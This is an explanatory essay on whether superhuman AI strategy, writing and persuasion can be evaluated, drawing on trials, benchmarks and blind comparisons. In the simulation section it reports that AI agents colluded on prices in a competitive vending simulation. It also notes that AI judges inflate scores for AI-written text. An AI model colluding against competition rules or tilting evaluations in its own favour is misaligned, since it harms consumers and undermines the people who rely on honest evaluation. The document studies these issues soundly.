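| 90% | 64% | about 10 | about 20 |

An adviser who raised a client's chance of success from 50% to nearly 100% would stand out quickly. Effects that large are probably rare in strategy, because rivals, customers and the economy also influence the result.

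A claim of superhuman ability is harder to test because the AI has to beat the best human advisers, not average ones. If the best advisers' plans succeed 60% of the time and the AI's succeed 65% of the time, evaluators need nearly 1,500 decisions from each to detect the difference. Companies have long hired human strategists without such evidence, so its absence won't stop them from using AI.

### Reading too much into success

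People tend to give good results too much weight when they judge decisions. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five studies in which undergraduates read about medical decisions or gambles and their outcomes. The students rated the decision-maker's thinking or competence, or their own willingness to let that person decide for them. They understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, so the outcome told them nothing new about the quality of the thinking. They still gave higher ratings when the decision had turned out well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first study with 692 people instead of 20 and found the same effect.

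A board, however, may not know everything that went into the AI's plan, so a good result should raise its opinion of the AI, but only a little, such as from 50% to 55%. Outcome bias would raise it more than it should. The board could try to avoid the bias by judging the plan's reasoning and ignoring the result, but that relies on the board's own judgement, and it may not be able to tell an excellent plan from a fairly good one.

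Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event may indicate poor forecasting ability. They support this with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts published in the Wall Street Journal. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the Journal data covered three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, and the experts who had a big success by going against the consensus were the worst forecasters over the long term.

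Extreme events are rare, and people who overreact to weak signals predict them more often. Suppose a boom happens in 5% of years. A careful forecaster predicts a boom in 20% of boom years and 1% of other years, while a reckless one predicts it in 50% of boom years and 40% of other years. If the two types are equally common, about 71% of the people who correctly called a boom will be reckless. Yet the careful forecaster is right in about 95% of all years, and the reckless one in about 60%.

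In the same way, an AI that often recommended very risky plans would lead to more of the spectacular successes and more of the bankruptcies. An AI company that published only its customers' success stories would hide those bankruptcies. Krakovsky (2004), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Denrell warns his students about studying only winners by pointing out that all successful executives brush their teeth.

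### Trials with real businesses

Researchers can reduce all three problems by giving advice to many businesses chosen at random. Each business still has only one result, but the businesses that didn't get the advice show roughly what would have happened to the others without it, and much of the luck averages out.

The most direct evidence comes from a trial in Kenya, described in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024). Otis and colleagues recruited 640 small-business owners and gave about half of them a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp, which answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other owners received business training guides, partly because any offer of help might have made owners think harder about their businesses. Otis and colleagues asked about revenue and profit three times before the trial and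 four times in the two months or so after it began.

On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. The estimated gain was 0.05 standard deviations on a combined measure of revenue and profit, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.16. For monthly profit, that is roughly a 7% loss to a 17% gain, so the trial couldn't rule out a valuable benefit. The interval is wide because these businesses differ so much. Otis and colleagues report in their appendix that monthly profit before the trial averaged 19,550 shillings, with a standard deviation of 23,420.

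The assistant's effect also differed between owners, which the average did not show. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the assistant reduced performance by nearly 10% for businesses that had been doing worse than most before the trial, and may have raised it by more than 15% for those that had been doing better. After correction for multiple comparisons, the p-values were 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain, so the evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit.

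Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and spending on advertising. Stronger owners found ideas that suited their business, such as renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafe. The trial therefore measured the quality of the advice and the owner's judgement together.

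This is very different from long-range strategy. The owners made decisions about prices and products, and the trial followed them for about two months. For that whole time, a good ten-year plan might look worse than doing nothing. GPT-4 is also far behind current models.

A later trial of a different kind of help found much larger effects. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) studied 515 fast-growing start-ups. All of them received AI tools and technical training, and a random group also received case studies of how other firms had reorganised around AI. Kim and colleagues report that this group earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others and was 18% more likely to gain paying customers. The result suggests that trials can measure the value of strategic information when the effect is large. But people chose that information, so the trial didn't test advice from an AI.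 The programme also lasted only ten weeks, and the gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so the average depends heavily on a small share of them.

*Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) registers a trial closer to the Kenyan one. The Ugandan trial has entrepreneurs in Kampala use a language model as a mentor.

### Rating plans before anyone carries them out

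Evaluators can get an answer much sooner by rating business plans. *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) reports on 52 students, 36 of whom had practised with an AI tool called Vantage. Business plans by the students who had practised scored 67.6% on average, compared with 60.5% for the others, a difference that was barely significant (p = 0.047). A plan that earns higher marks may not lead to a more successful business.

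Evaluators could also test how well an AI judges business plans by comparing its ratings with those of professional investors. This is quick, but it would penalise an AI that was better than the investors, just as scoring research proposals by agreement with experts would. Evaluators could instead wait to see which businesses succeed and check whether the AI or the investors had rated the plans more accurately. But investors give the companies they choose money and contacts, and the companies they reject may never open, so the results would partly reflect the investors' choices. A fund could fix this by also backing a random selection of the plans it would normally reject, though that would be expensive.

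Such a test could run for several years, which is closer to the timescale of strategy, but it would still test whether the AI can recognise a good plan rather than devise one.

### Businesses that can be run again

In a simulation, evaluators can run the same business again with a different manager and see how other decisions would have turned out. The best-known example is a simulated vending machine built by Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents. In the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs the machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. The score is the average final bank balance over five runs.

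By late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. Andon Labs gives margins of $2,094 for Opus 5 and $1,181 for Opus 4.7, so the $245 between them is too small to show which is better. Astra's lead of about $4,300 is much more convincing. Luck still affects results in a simulation, but evaluators can reduce its effect on the average by running the simulation more times.

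A model writes 60 to 100 million tokens to get through the simulated year, but the strategy is simple: buy cheaply, keep the machine stocked and keep track of orders and deliveries. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that every model tested in the original version had runs that went badly wrong, often because it forgot orders or misread delivery schedules. The test mostly measures whether a model can keep acting sensibly for a long time, which is only part of a strategist's job.

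Replaying a business is informative only if the simulated world reacts as the real one would. In Petersson's simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most runs. Anthropic later had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a real vending business in its San Francisco office. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that the model sold items at a loss and gave some away. Staff had talked it into steep discounts, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Andon Labs has since added dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands to its simulation.

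A simulation can also reward strategies that no real company should use. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models began coordinating their prices in a version with several competing machines. Real shops that did this would break competition law in most countries. The simulated suppliers are also language models, so an agent could in principle talk one into giving away its stock.

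These problems are likely to get worse for a superhuman strategist. The rules of chess determine everything that can happen, so a computer can simulate the game exactly. The designers of a business simulation have to decide how customers and rivals will react, and they can only base that on past behavior. The most valuable superhuman plans may be ones that nobody has tried, where the simulation is least reliable.

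Andon Labs also lets models run real businesses, which avoids the problem but makes the results noisy again. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models choose their own business ideas and compete to make the most profit. One listing had 15 businesses with 12 sales between them, and each was losing money, from $18 to $503. New businesses often lose money at first, so these losses are weak evidence about the quality of the ideas. The company also gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco, with two human employees and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Without sales, the rent alone would use up the money in just over 13 months. Whether the shop succeeds or fails, it will provide only a single result.

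### Pooling many small decisions

Researchers can measure the value of ordinary business advice by combining thousands of small cases. *The Impact of Publicly Funded Small Business Advisory Services* (2026) did this for human advisers in the United States, using changes in firms' distance from the nearest advice centre. It estimates that one extra hour of consulting a year raises a firm's revenue by 3.6% to 5.2%.

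Pooling results across companies should be easier with AI, because one system can advise thousands of companies at once. A developer could give half of them advice from a new model and half from an old one, and collect the 1,500 results per group within months.

Trusting an AI's strategic advice because of its record on small, frequent decisions assumes that the same skill carries over to large, rare ones. A cafe owner who raises the price of coffee sees the effect within weeks and can change it back. A board that merges with a rival can't undo the merger, and the information it most needs may not exist yet. An AI that is excellent at pricing may be no better than people at choosing mergers.

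Pooling also assumes that advice to one company doesn't affect the results of the others. If an AI tells one bakery in a town to cut its prices, that bakery may win customers, but if the AI tells every bakery to do so, they may all lose money. A small trial would then make the advice look better than it would be if everyone used it.

### Early signs of a late result

Evaluators who can't wait ten years could measure something that usually comes before long-term success, such as customer numbers after six months. This works only if a plan that improves the early measure also improves the final result by a predictable amount. A strong past correlation between the two isn't enough. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but in a large trial, patients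 taking the drugs died more often than patients taking a placebo.

Early results can also mislead in business. A company can raise its profits for several years by cutting maintenance and research, while a company that invests heavily may look weak for just as long. Early measures would favour the first company, so an AI trained on them might learn to recommend plans that look good early.

Some trials of AI advice measure outcomes even further from profit. In *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed*, Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana (2026) registered a trial in Tanzania and will ask participants after six months about their borrowing, financial literacy and business skills. Changes in these may well lead to higher incomes, but someone would have to check that separately.

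A better approach may be to have the AI predict the early results of its plan before the company starts. The furniture retailer's AI might say that profits will fall for two years, that online sales will pass shop sales in the third year, and that a particular rival will copy the plan. Accurate predictions would show that the AI understood the market, but not that the plan was better than keeping the shops open.

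### When sound advice looks wrong

A superhuman adviser is most valuable when it disagrees with a board, but the board is then likely to overrule it. Suppose an AI and a board agree on 80 decisions out of 100, and the board accepts the AI's advice on five of the other 20. The AI's record then covers 85 decisions, but on 80 of them its advice made no difference because the board would have made the same choice anyway. There are no results for the 15 suggestions that the board rejected, which may include the best ones.

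In the Kenyan trial, the results of the advice depended heavily on which suggestions owners chose to follow. Weaker owners received both tailored and generic suggestions but tended to act on the generic ones. GPT-4 was not a superhuman adviser, so this doesn't show that they rejected brilliant ideas. But a better adviser might have helped them very little if they had kept choosing advice that sounded familiar.

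Boards can also abandon a good plan too early. If the furniture retailer's profits fall for two years, as the AI predicted, the directors may lose their nerve and reopen the shops. The company would then have paid for the change without getting the benefit, and the failure would count against the AI.

The board could follow all of the AI's advice, but a handful of results wouldn't give it enough reason to trust the AI. It would be safer to test disagreements on decisions where a mistake would do little harm. The board could agree in advance to toss a coin each time, and follow the AI on heads and its own view on tails. To detect an improvement in the success rate from 50% to 60%, it would need nearly 800 disagreements. A retailer with hundreds of shops could manage that for prices or shop layouts, but a government deciding whether to join an alliance would have to assume that the AI's record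 on smaller decisions carried over.

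## Who can judge writing that surpasses its judges?

A business plan eventually produces profits or losses, even if they prove little about the plan. People can also test some writing by its results. Assembly instructions, for example, work if readers can put the chair together. But a novel's sales, prizes and place on school reading lists are just more judgements by buyers, prize juries and teachers.

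A claim that an AI writes better than any human can therefore mean different things, depending on whose opinion counts:

- Ordinary readers prefer its writing to the best human writing when they don't know which is which.
- Expert readers, such as editors, critics and professional writers, prefer it under the same conditions.
- Readers still admire it decades later, after fashions have changed.

Evaluators can test within weeks whether ordinary and expert readers prefer AI writing to the best human writing. Testing whether readers will admire it for decades takes as long as checking a forecast about the 2060s. A piece of writing can also pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, ordinary readers may prefer a thriller to a great poem, but the thriller may disappear from shops within five years.

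### Hume's qualified judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume tried to explain why some opinions about writing deserve more weight than others. He argued that when two works are far apart in quality, nobody believes that all opinions about them are equally good. Anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal would look ridiculous. Hume was answering the sceptical view that no opinion about beauty is better than another, because beauty exists only in the mind of the person who sees it.

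Hume's standard of taste is the shared verdict of critics who have good sense, notice small details, have long practice, have compared many works and are free of prejudice. He illustrates the eye for detail with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a barrel of wine. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom.

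The key in the barrel was an outcome that people could check the tasters' judgment against, as they can with forecasts and computer code, but writing rarely provides one. Hume instead proposes showing a bad critic that a principle he already accepts when judging other works also applies to this one. He adds that the tasters would have been right even if nobody had emptied the barrel, but proving it would have been much harder.

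Hume also appeals to the test of time. He argues that fashion or authority can make a bad poet popular for a while, but that Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later. Friday (1998), in *Hume's Sceptical Standard of Taste*, notes that Hume's essay hints at several standards, including ideal judges and the test of time, but suggests there is only one.

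These two standards give different results for one of Hume's own examples. He thought it as absurd to call John Bunyan the equal of the essayist Joseph Addison as to call Ogilby the equal of Milton. Today Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* is a classic, and few people outside universities read Addison. Hume was about as well qualified as any critic of his century, but later readers disagreed with him about a comparison he thought was obvious.

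### Blind comparisons

The most detailed blind comparison of AI and trained writers is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). Its 28 human writers came mostly from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. They and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) were each asked to write up to 450 words in the style of a celebrated author such as Margaret Atwood or Salman Rushdie. All of them received a summary of what the passage should contain, a description of the author's style and 20 sample extracts. The 28 writers and 516 college graduates recruited online then judged pairs of passages, with no writer judging their own.

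Chakrabarty and colleagues also gave GPT-4o further training, called fine-tuning, on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time. After that, the expert readers chose the AI passage as better written about 58% of the time, and the general readers about 70%. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report majority votes from the same experts and from a smaller group of 131 general readers:

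| How the AI produced the passage | Pairs where most experts preferred the AI | Pairs where most general readers preferred the AI |
|---|---|---|
| From the same instructions as the writers | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| After training on the author's complete works | 62.2% | 68.9% |

Before the AI was fine-tuned, expert and general readers would have given opposite answers on whether it writes better than trained writers. They were probably looking for different things. General readers often praised a passage for being easy to follow, while experts wrote about the narrator's voice, the imagery and the characters' inner lives. One general reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist famous for long sentences. Hume held that critics should judge a work by its purpose, and by that standard the complaint was a mistake. But the reader may still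 have accurately reported not enjoying the passage.

The experts also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement on writing quality was 0.41 before fine-tuning and 0.67 after it, while the general readers' was 0.08 and 0.12. The general readers leaned towards the AI as a group, but their individual choices matched only slightly more often than chance would predict.

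Fine-tuning seems to have removed the habits that made the AI's writing recognisable. An AI detector flagged 97% of the passages written from instructions alone but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the more strongly the detector flagged a passage, the less likely the experts were to choose it, and clichés explained about a sixth of that effect. So the experts' original preference for human writing may have been partly a dislike of a few noticeable faults, which further training could fix.

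None of this shows that AI writing is superhuman. The human competitors were talented students imitating other people's styles for $75 a passage. Chakrabarty and Dhillon left out the celebrated authors' own passages because readers might have recognised them or found them online. The fine-tuned model had learned from each author's complete works, while the writers had 20 extracts and whatever they had read before. The 90 comparisons with fine-tuned output used only 30 different AI passages, each paired with three human ones. All the models are old, though, so current systems might do better.

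The passages were also short. Mauk, in *a simple question about ai and art*, asks why nearly all such tests use brief excerpts and models trained to imitate particular professionals. Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that a short passage isolates the style that a longer work must sustain, and that the models of the time couldn't write a coherent long narrative on their own. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it means the result doesn't apply to novels.

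A test with longer texts had the opposite result. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) had keen readers of fiction compare human and AI translations of 8,000-word extracts from published books. They preferred the human translations overall, although they often found the AI versions readable and had trouble telling which was which. Translating a novel is different from writing one, and each book had only two readers. Still, the result fits Hume's remark that showy beauty pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome. He advised critics to read an important work more than once, which almost no blind comparison requires.

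Large public tests have the same weakness. In March 2026 the New York Times published a quiz that asked readers which of two passages they preferred. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, more than 86,000 people took it and 54% preferred the AI text. FlowingData's *ai or human writing passages* (2026) points out that isolated passages don't require the writer to stay coherent for long. An online post, *hot take problems with ai prose*, objects to the quiz's comments on its answers, which called "As well ask men what they think of stone," a line from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*, clunky. The post calls it perhaps the strongest sentence in any of the passages.

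Read's *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* discusses a 2024 study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery in which participants told AI poems from human ones with 46.6% accuracy, slightly worse than guessing. The participants also rated the AI poems more favourably. Read infers that they could distinguish the two kinds of poem to some extent but had the labels the wrong way round. A blind preference can therefore be consistent without being a sign of good judgement.

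### AI judges and their biases

Developers also use AI judges to score writing against a rubric or pick the better of two pieces. *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026) reports that AI judges of creative work tend to give overly high marks for subjective qualities and to favour longer answers even when a shorter one is better. Asking the judge to reason in more steps can make the length bias worse. Separating the analysis of a piece from its scoring reduced the length bias slightly.

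A more serious problem for claims of superhuman writing is that AI judges favour AI prose. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 amateur stories from a Reddit dataset with 100 stories by five AI models. People and an AI judge scored the stories out of 5 without knowing who had written them. For creativity, people gave the human stories 3.16 on average and the AI stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI judge gave the human stories 4.90 on average and every AI story 5. A judge that gives decent AI stories full marks can't score a superhuman story any higher.

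The AI judge was also a poor guide to which human stories people liked. Tutone and colleagues found that its agreement with people was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship. People's creativity ratings were closely related to how novel and surprising a story was, while the AI judge's were most closely related to how detailed it was.

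The same bias appears in other kinds of writing. *LitReview Arena* (2026) compared literature reviews, which summarise the research on a topic. Experts ranked the human drafts first, but an AI judge rated overall usefulness on the Elo scale used in chess and gave the human drafts 310 and GPT-5.2's drafts 2490. At those ratings, the human drafts would win fewer than one comparison in 100,000. In the translation study, every automatic judge preferred the AI translations. AI judges favour AI writing even when human experts don't, so an AI judge's verdict that a system writes better than people is very weak evidence that it does.

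Using several AI judges doesn't solve this. *SAGE* (2026) reports more than 94% agreement between AI evaluators of literature, but judges with the same bias would also agree. It is an open question whether models from different families agree as much.

### Whose taste the benchmarks encode

Creative-writing benchmarks rank AI models by their judges' preferences. In one widely used test, EQ-Bench Creative Writing, the judge is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. According to CodeSOTA, each model responds to 32 writing prompts three times. The judge marks the responses against a rubric and then compares them in pairs, with corrections for biases such as favouring longer answers. The ranking therefore reflects one older model's preferences, adjusted by the benchmark's designers, even though that model now judges much more capable ones.

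*LitBench* (2026) provides some evidence of how closely this judge's taste matches that of human readers. It tested AI judges on 2,480 pairs of stories from Reddit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the ready-made judges, agreed with human preferences 73% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Judges that the researchers trained on another 43,827 pairs reached 78%, but they learned what Reddit users like, which may be quite different from what a literary editor would choose.

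Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* uses professional writers as judges. Surge AI argues that casual voters reward confident prose and miss mistakes that only careful reading reveals, such as a character who sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair that was never there. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the ranking with 1118 points, plus or minus about 21, and Gemini 3.6 Flash had 1075. If the points work like chess ratings, Fable 5 would win about 56% of comparisons between the two.

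Surge AI sells evaluation data, so it benefits if developers believe they need expert judges. Its criticism of casual voting is still plausible because it fits the gap between expert and general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment. But the benchmark also covers business and everyday writing, and it ranks AI models only against each other, not against the best human authors.

Experts' agreement about work below their own level is also little evidence that they can judge work above it. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) cites a common approach in psychology that counts a piece of work as creative to the extent that experts independently agree that it is. It also cites a 2004 study that found "an extremely high level" of agreement among experts about teenagers' essays, poems and stories, but those experts were presumably much better writers than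 the teenagers.

### Two novels

Suppose a novel's quality is the number of merits it has. The best human novel of the year has ten, and good critics notice them all. An AI's novel has twelve, but three are of a kind that no living critic has learned to notice. The critics count nine merits in the AI's novel and ten in the human one, so they all prefer the human novel.

Adding more critics makes this wrong verdict look more certain, since they all miss the same three merits. A detailed rubric doesn't help either. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* quotes an argument by Zou and Xu that a rubric fixes its criteria in advance, while excellent creative work can be valuable in ways the evaluator never expected.

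The critics can still rank the novels correctly without seeing every merit. If only one of the twelve merits were invisible to them, they would count eleven and prefer the AI's novel, but they would underestimate how much better it was. Judges can therefore recognise some writing that surpasses them, as long as enough of its advantage comes from familiar merits.

The publisher could look for other evidence, but each kind leaves something out:

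| Evidence | What it could reveal | What it couldn't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' ratings | Whether the novel has the merits that critics already value | Whether a lower rating means a worse novel or an unfamiliar one |
| Sales | Whether people want to buy it and recommend it to friends | How much the cover, the price and the publicity contributed |
| Influence on later writers | Whether other novelists found something in it worth borrowing | Whether an ignored novel deserved to have influence |

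Influence is the most promising of the three, because it can reveal merits that critics missed. Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick* sold poorly when it was published in 1851, and critics did not treat it as a masterpiece until the 1920s. But people know about *Moby-Dick* because its reputation recovered. An equally good novel that vanished in 1851 and was never rediscovered would have left no evidence that critics were wrong about it.

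Influence may also become harder to interpret as more writers use AI. If an AI company trains its models on the new novel, the novel's style could spread to thousands of books by writers who never admired it or even read it.

### Can judges learn to see what they missed?

A sceptic would say the three extra merits aren't merits. A mathematical proof can be correct even if nobody understands it, but a novel exists to affect its readers, so it means nothing to call a feature of a novel good if no reader could ever respond to it. The sceptic seems right about features that no possible reader could appreciate, and a claim of superhuman writing that depends on them has no content to test.

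But critics have only not noticed the three merits in the example yet. Hume observes that many people have only a faint sense of beauty on their own but enjoy a fine passage once someone points it out. He also notes that people tend to assume the best work they know is the best possible. So the claim that the AI's novel is better can mean that critics would prefer it after learning to notice what is in it, and evaluators can test that.

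Evaluators could ask critics to rate the AI's novel and the human novel, give them a guide to the AI's novel, and have them read and rate both again. But a guide can also lead critics to admire a bad book, especially if a persuasive AI system wrote the guide. To control for this, the evaluators could write equally enthusiastic guides to the human novel and to a mediocre one. If the critics' ratings of all three novels rose by the same amount, the guides were probably responsible. If only the AI novel's rating rose, and the rise lasted a year, that would be much better evidence of its quality.

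The evaluators could also check whether the critics had learned to see something new by asking them to sort passages they had never read, some with the new feature and some without it, without a guide. This test is close to Hume's key in the barrel because it has right answers. Sorting the passages correctly would show that the critics could detect the feature, but not that the feature was good. To judge that, the evaluators would still depend on whether the critics valued the feature once they could see it.

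Critics who had learned to notice the same things might still disagree about which novel was better. Hume accepted that some differences in taste are nobody's fault, and suggested that a reader's favourite author might be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. If trained critics differed in this way, some could truthfully call the AI's novel the best they had read while others truthfully disagreed, and "superhuman" would describe how a particular group of readers responded to the novel.

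All of this has to happen before the critics learn who wrote the books. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers in their study after revealing which of the passages they had preferred were by AI. Many said they had lost confidence in their own taste. One worried that they had been looking mainly for readability, and might have chosen the easier passage over the more original one. That may have been an insight, or an excuse for having preferred the AI's passage. We can't tell which from the interviews, because the writers were reconsidering their choices after learning which passages were by AI.

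The method also works only for writing that is slightly beyond its critics' current judgment. A critic might learn to notice one new kind of merit in a few weeks. But if only people who had grown up reading many similar novels could appreciate a novel, evaluators would have to wait for those novels to be written and those readers to grow up, and the method would take as long as the test of time.

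## Is superhuman persuasion checkable?

Researchers can check persuasion against results, though people often list it with writing and strategy among the abilities that nobody can check this way. A persuader tries to change what someone thinks or does, and an experimenter can measure that change. The experimenter can also repeat the test with thousands of people assigned at random, which a board can't do with a ten-year plan.

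A survey can check persuasion against an outcome by measuring whether a message changes people's views on its topic. If the message is about the pension age, for example, the experimenter can ask people's views on the pension age before and after they read it, and compare the change with that of people who read something else. Asking readers how persuasive they found the message is only a judgement-based check. Some people may still say what they think the experimenter wants to hear, so a donation to a cause the message supports is better evidence than a survey answer.

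### Chatbots against champion debaters

The most demanding test so far is *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute. They ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the pension age, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, typically for 14 minutes, with a human or an AI that argued for the policy, and rated their agreement again. The experimenters didn't tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the persuader's effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, adjusted for their starting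 views.

The six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were told to persuade by supplying information. Their strongest opponents were 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (95% interval) |
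|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7–9.7) |
| Top tenth of a 1,154-person persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1–7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3–7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1–6.1) |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5–5.7) |

For the last row, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could easily be due to chance.

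Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each person's effect separately. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, below the AI's 13.9. Each debater had only about 20 conversations in the first experiment, so the estimates are noisy, and the statistical method pulls them towards the group average. But even without that adjustment, only three debaters scored significantly above the AI, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance if all 318 were exactly as good as the AI. Someone more persuasive than the AI may exist, but this sample provides no evidence of one.

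### How much of the advantage is typing speed

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a slowed-down AI that wrote about 51 words per message after a delay of about 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

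The researchers think the AI usually wins because it delivers more facts. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down, and the types of persuader that made more claims generally changed more minds. That is plausible, but the slowed-down AI differed in both message length and delay, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In *Just the Facts* (2026), which tested conversations meant to talk people out of conspiracy theories, halving the AI's word count made no detectable difference, while forbidding it to use evidence made it much less persuasive.

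The experiments therefore support the claim that AI is a superhuman persuader in text chat, but not the claim that it argues better per word than a champion debater. The set-up also favored the AI, because the human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. People talk much faster than they type, so the gap might be smaller in spoken conversation, but nobody has run the same comparison with these experts speaking.

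### Real money

People can change their opinion of a policy without acting on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI models talked to 14,779 British adults about real petitions. The conversations made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 points in another. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not win the most signatures. Supplying information about the issue was one of the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. The experiments compared only 15 versions in one case and eight in the other, too few to rule out a moderate link between changing attitudes and winning signatures, but a proven advantage in changing attitudes can't be assumed to extend to actions.

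In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured donations. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After talking to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised an extra 17.2 pence per person, nearly three times the canvassers' 6.4 pence. In a revised version of the paper, the figures are 21.3 and 6.6 pence, a ratio of more than three.

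The AI's lead over the canvassers is better established than the ratio. In the first version the lead was 10.8 pence, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1. But the canvassers' own effect had an interval from 0 to 12.8 pence, so the true ratio could be well below or far above three. The canvassers were typing to strangers, which isn't how they usually raise money. People may also give away a £1 bonus they have just received more readily than £10 a month from their wages.

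These results clearly improve on earlier ones. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found chatbots about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a human, which, unlike a chatbot, can't answer questions.

### How long the change lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back, typically ten months after the first two experiments and five months after the third. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, so the AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. People from the donation experiment received another £1, and the earlier conversations no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

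This follow-up wasn't part of the original plan, and people who answer a survey months later may differ from those who don't. But other studies also found that effects fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of a chatbot's effect remained after a month. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), an AI tutor corrected false beliefs better than a textbook passage did, but much of its advantage was gone after two months.

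Fading matters more for some purposes than others. A charity keeps a donation even if the donor later forgets the conversation, but a campaign that changes someone's mind in March needs the change to last until an election in November. Repeated conversations might sustain an effect, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave that to future research.

### Outside a paid survey

In these experiments, participants heard from one persuader and then answered questions. Nobody argued the other side, as a rival campaign or a spouse would outside the experiment. If rival campaigns used equally persuasive AI, much of the effect might cancel out.

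Warning people can also reduce the effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people who learned that a chatbot intended to persuade them, and how, shifted their views by 6.3 points instead of about 13. Telling people only that it was an AI made no difference. The warning in *Just the Facts* had no detectable effect, perhaps because people were hearing evidence against a conspiracy theory instead of arguments about policy.

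Researchers also paid the participants, who might otherwise have ignored the messages. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an estimate from one pair of experiments that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. But traditional methods could reach more people.

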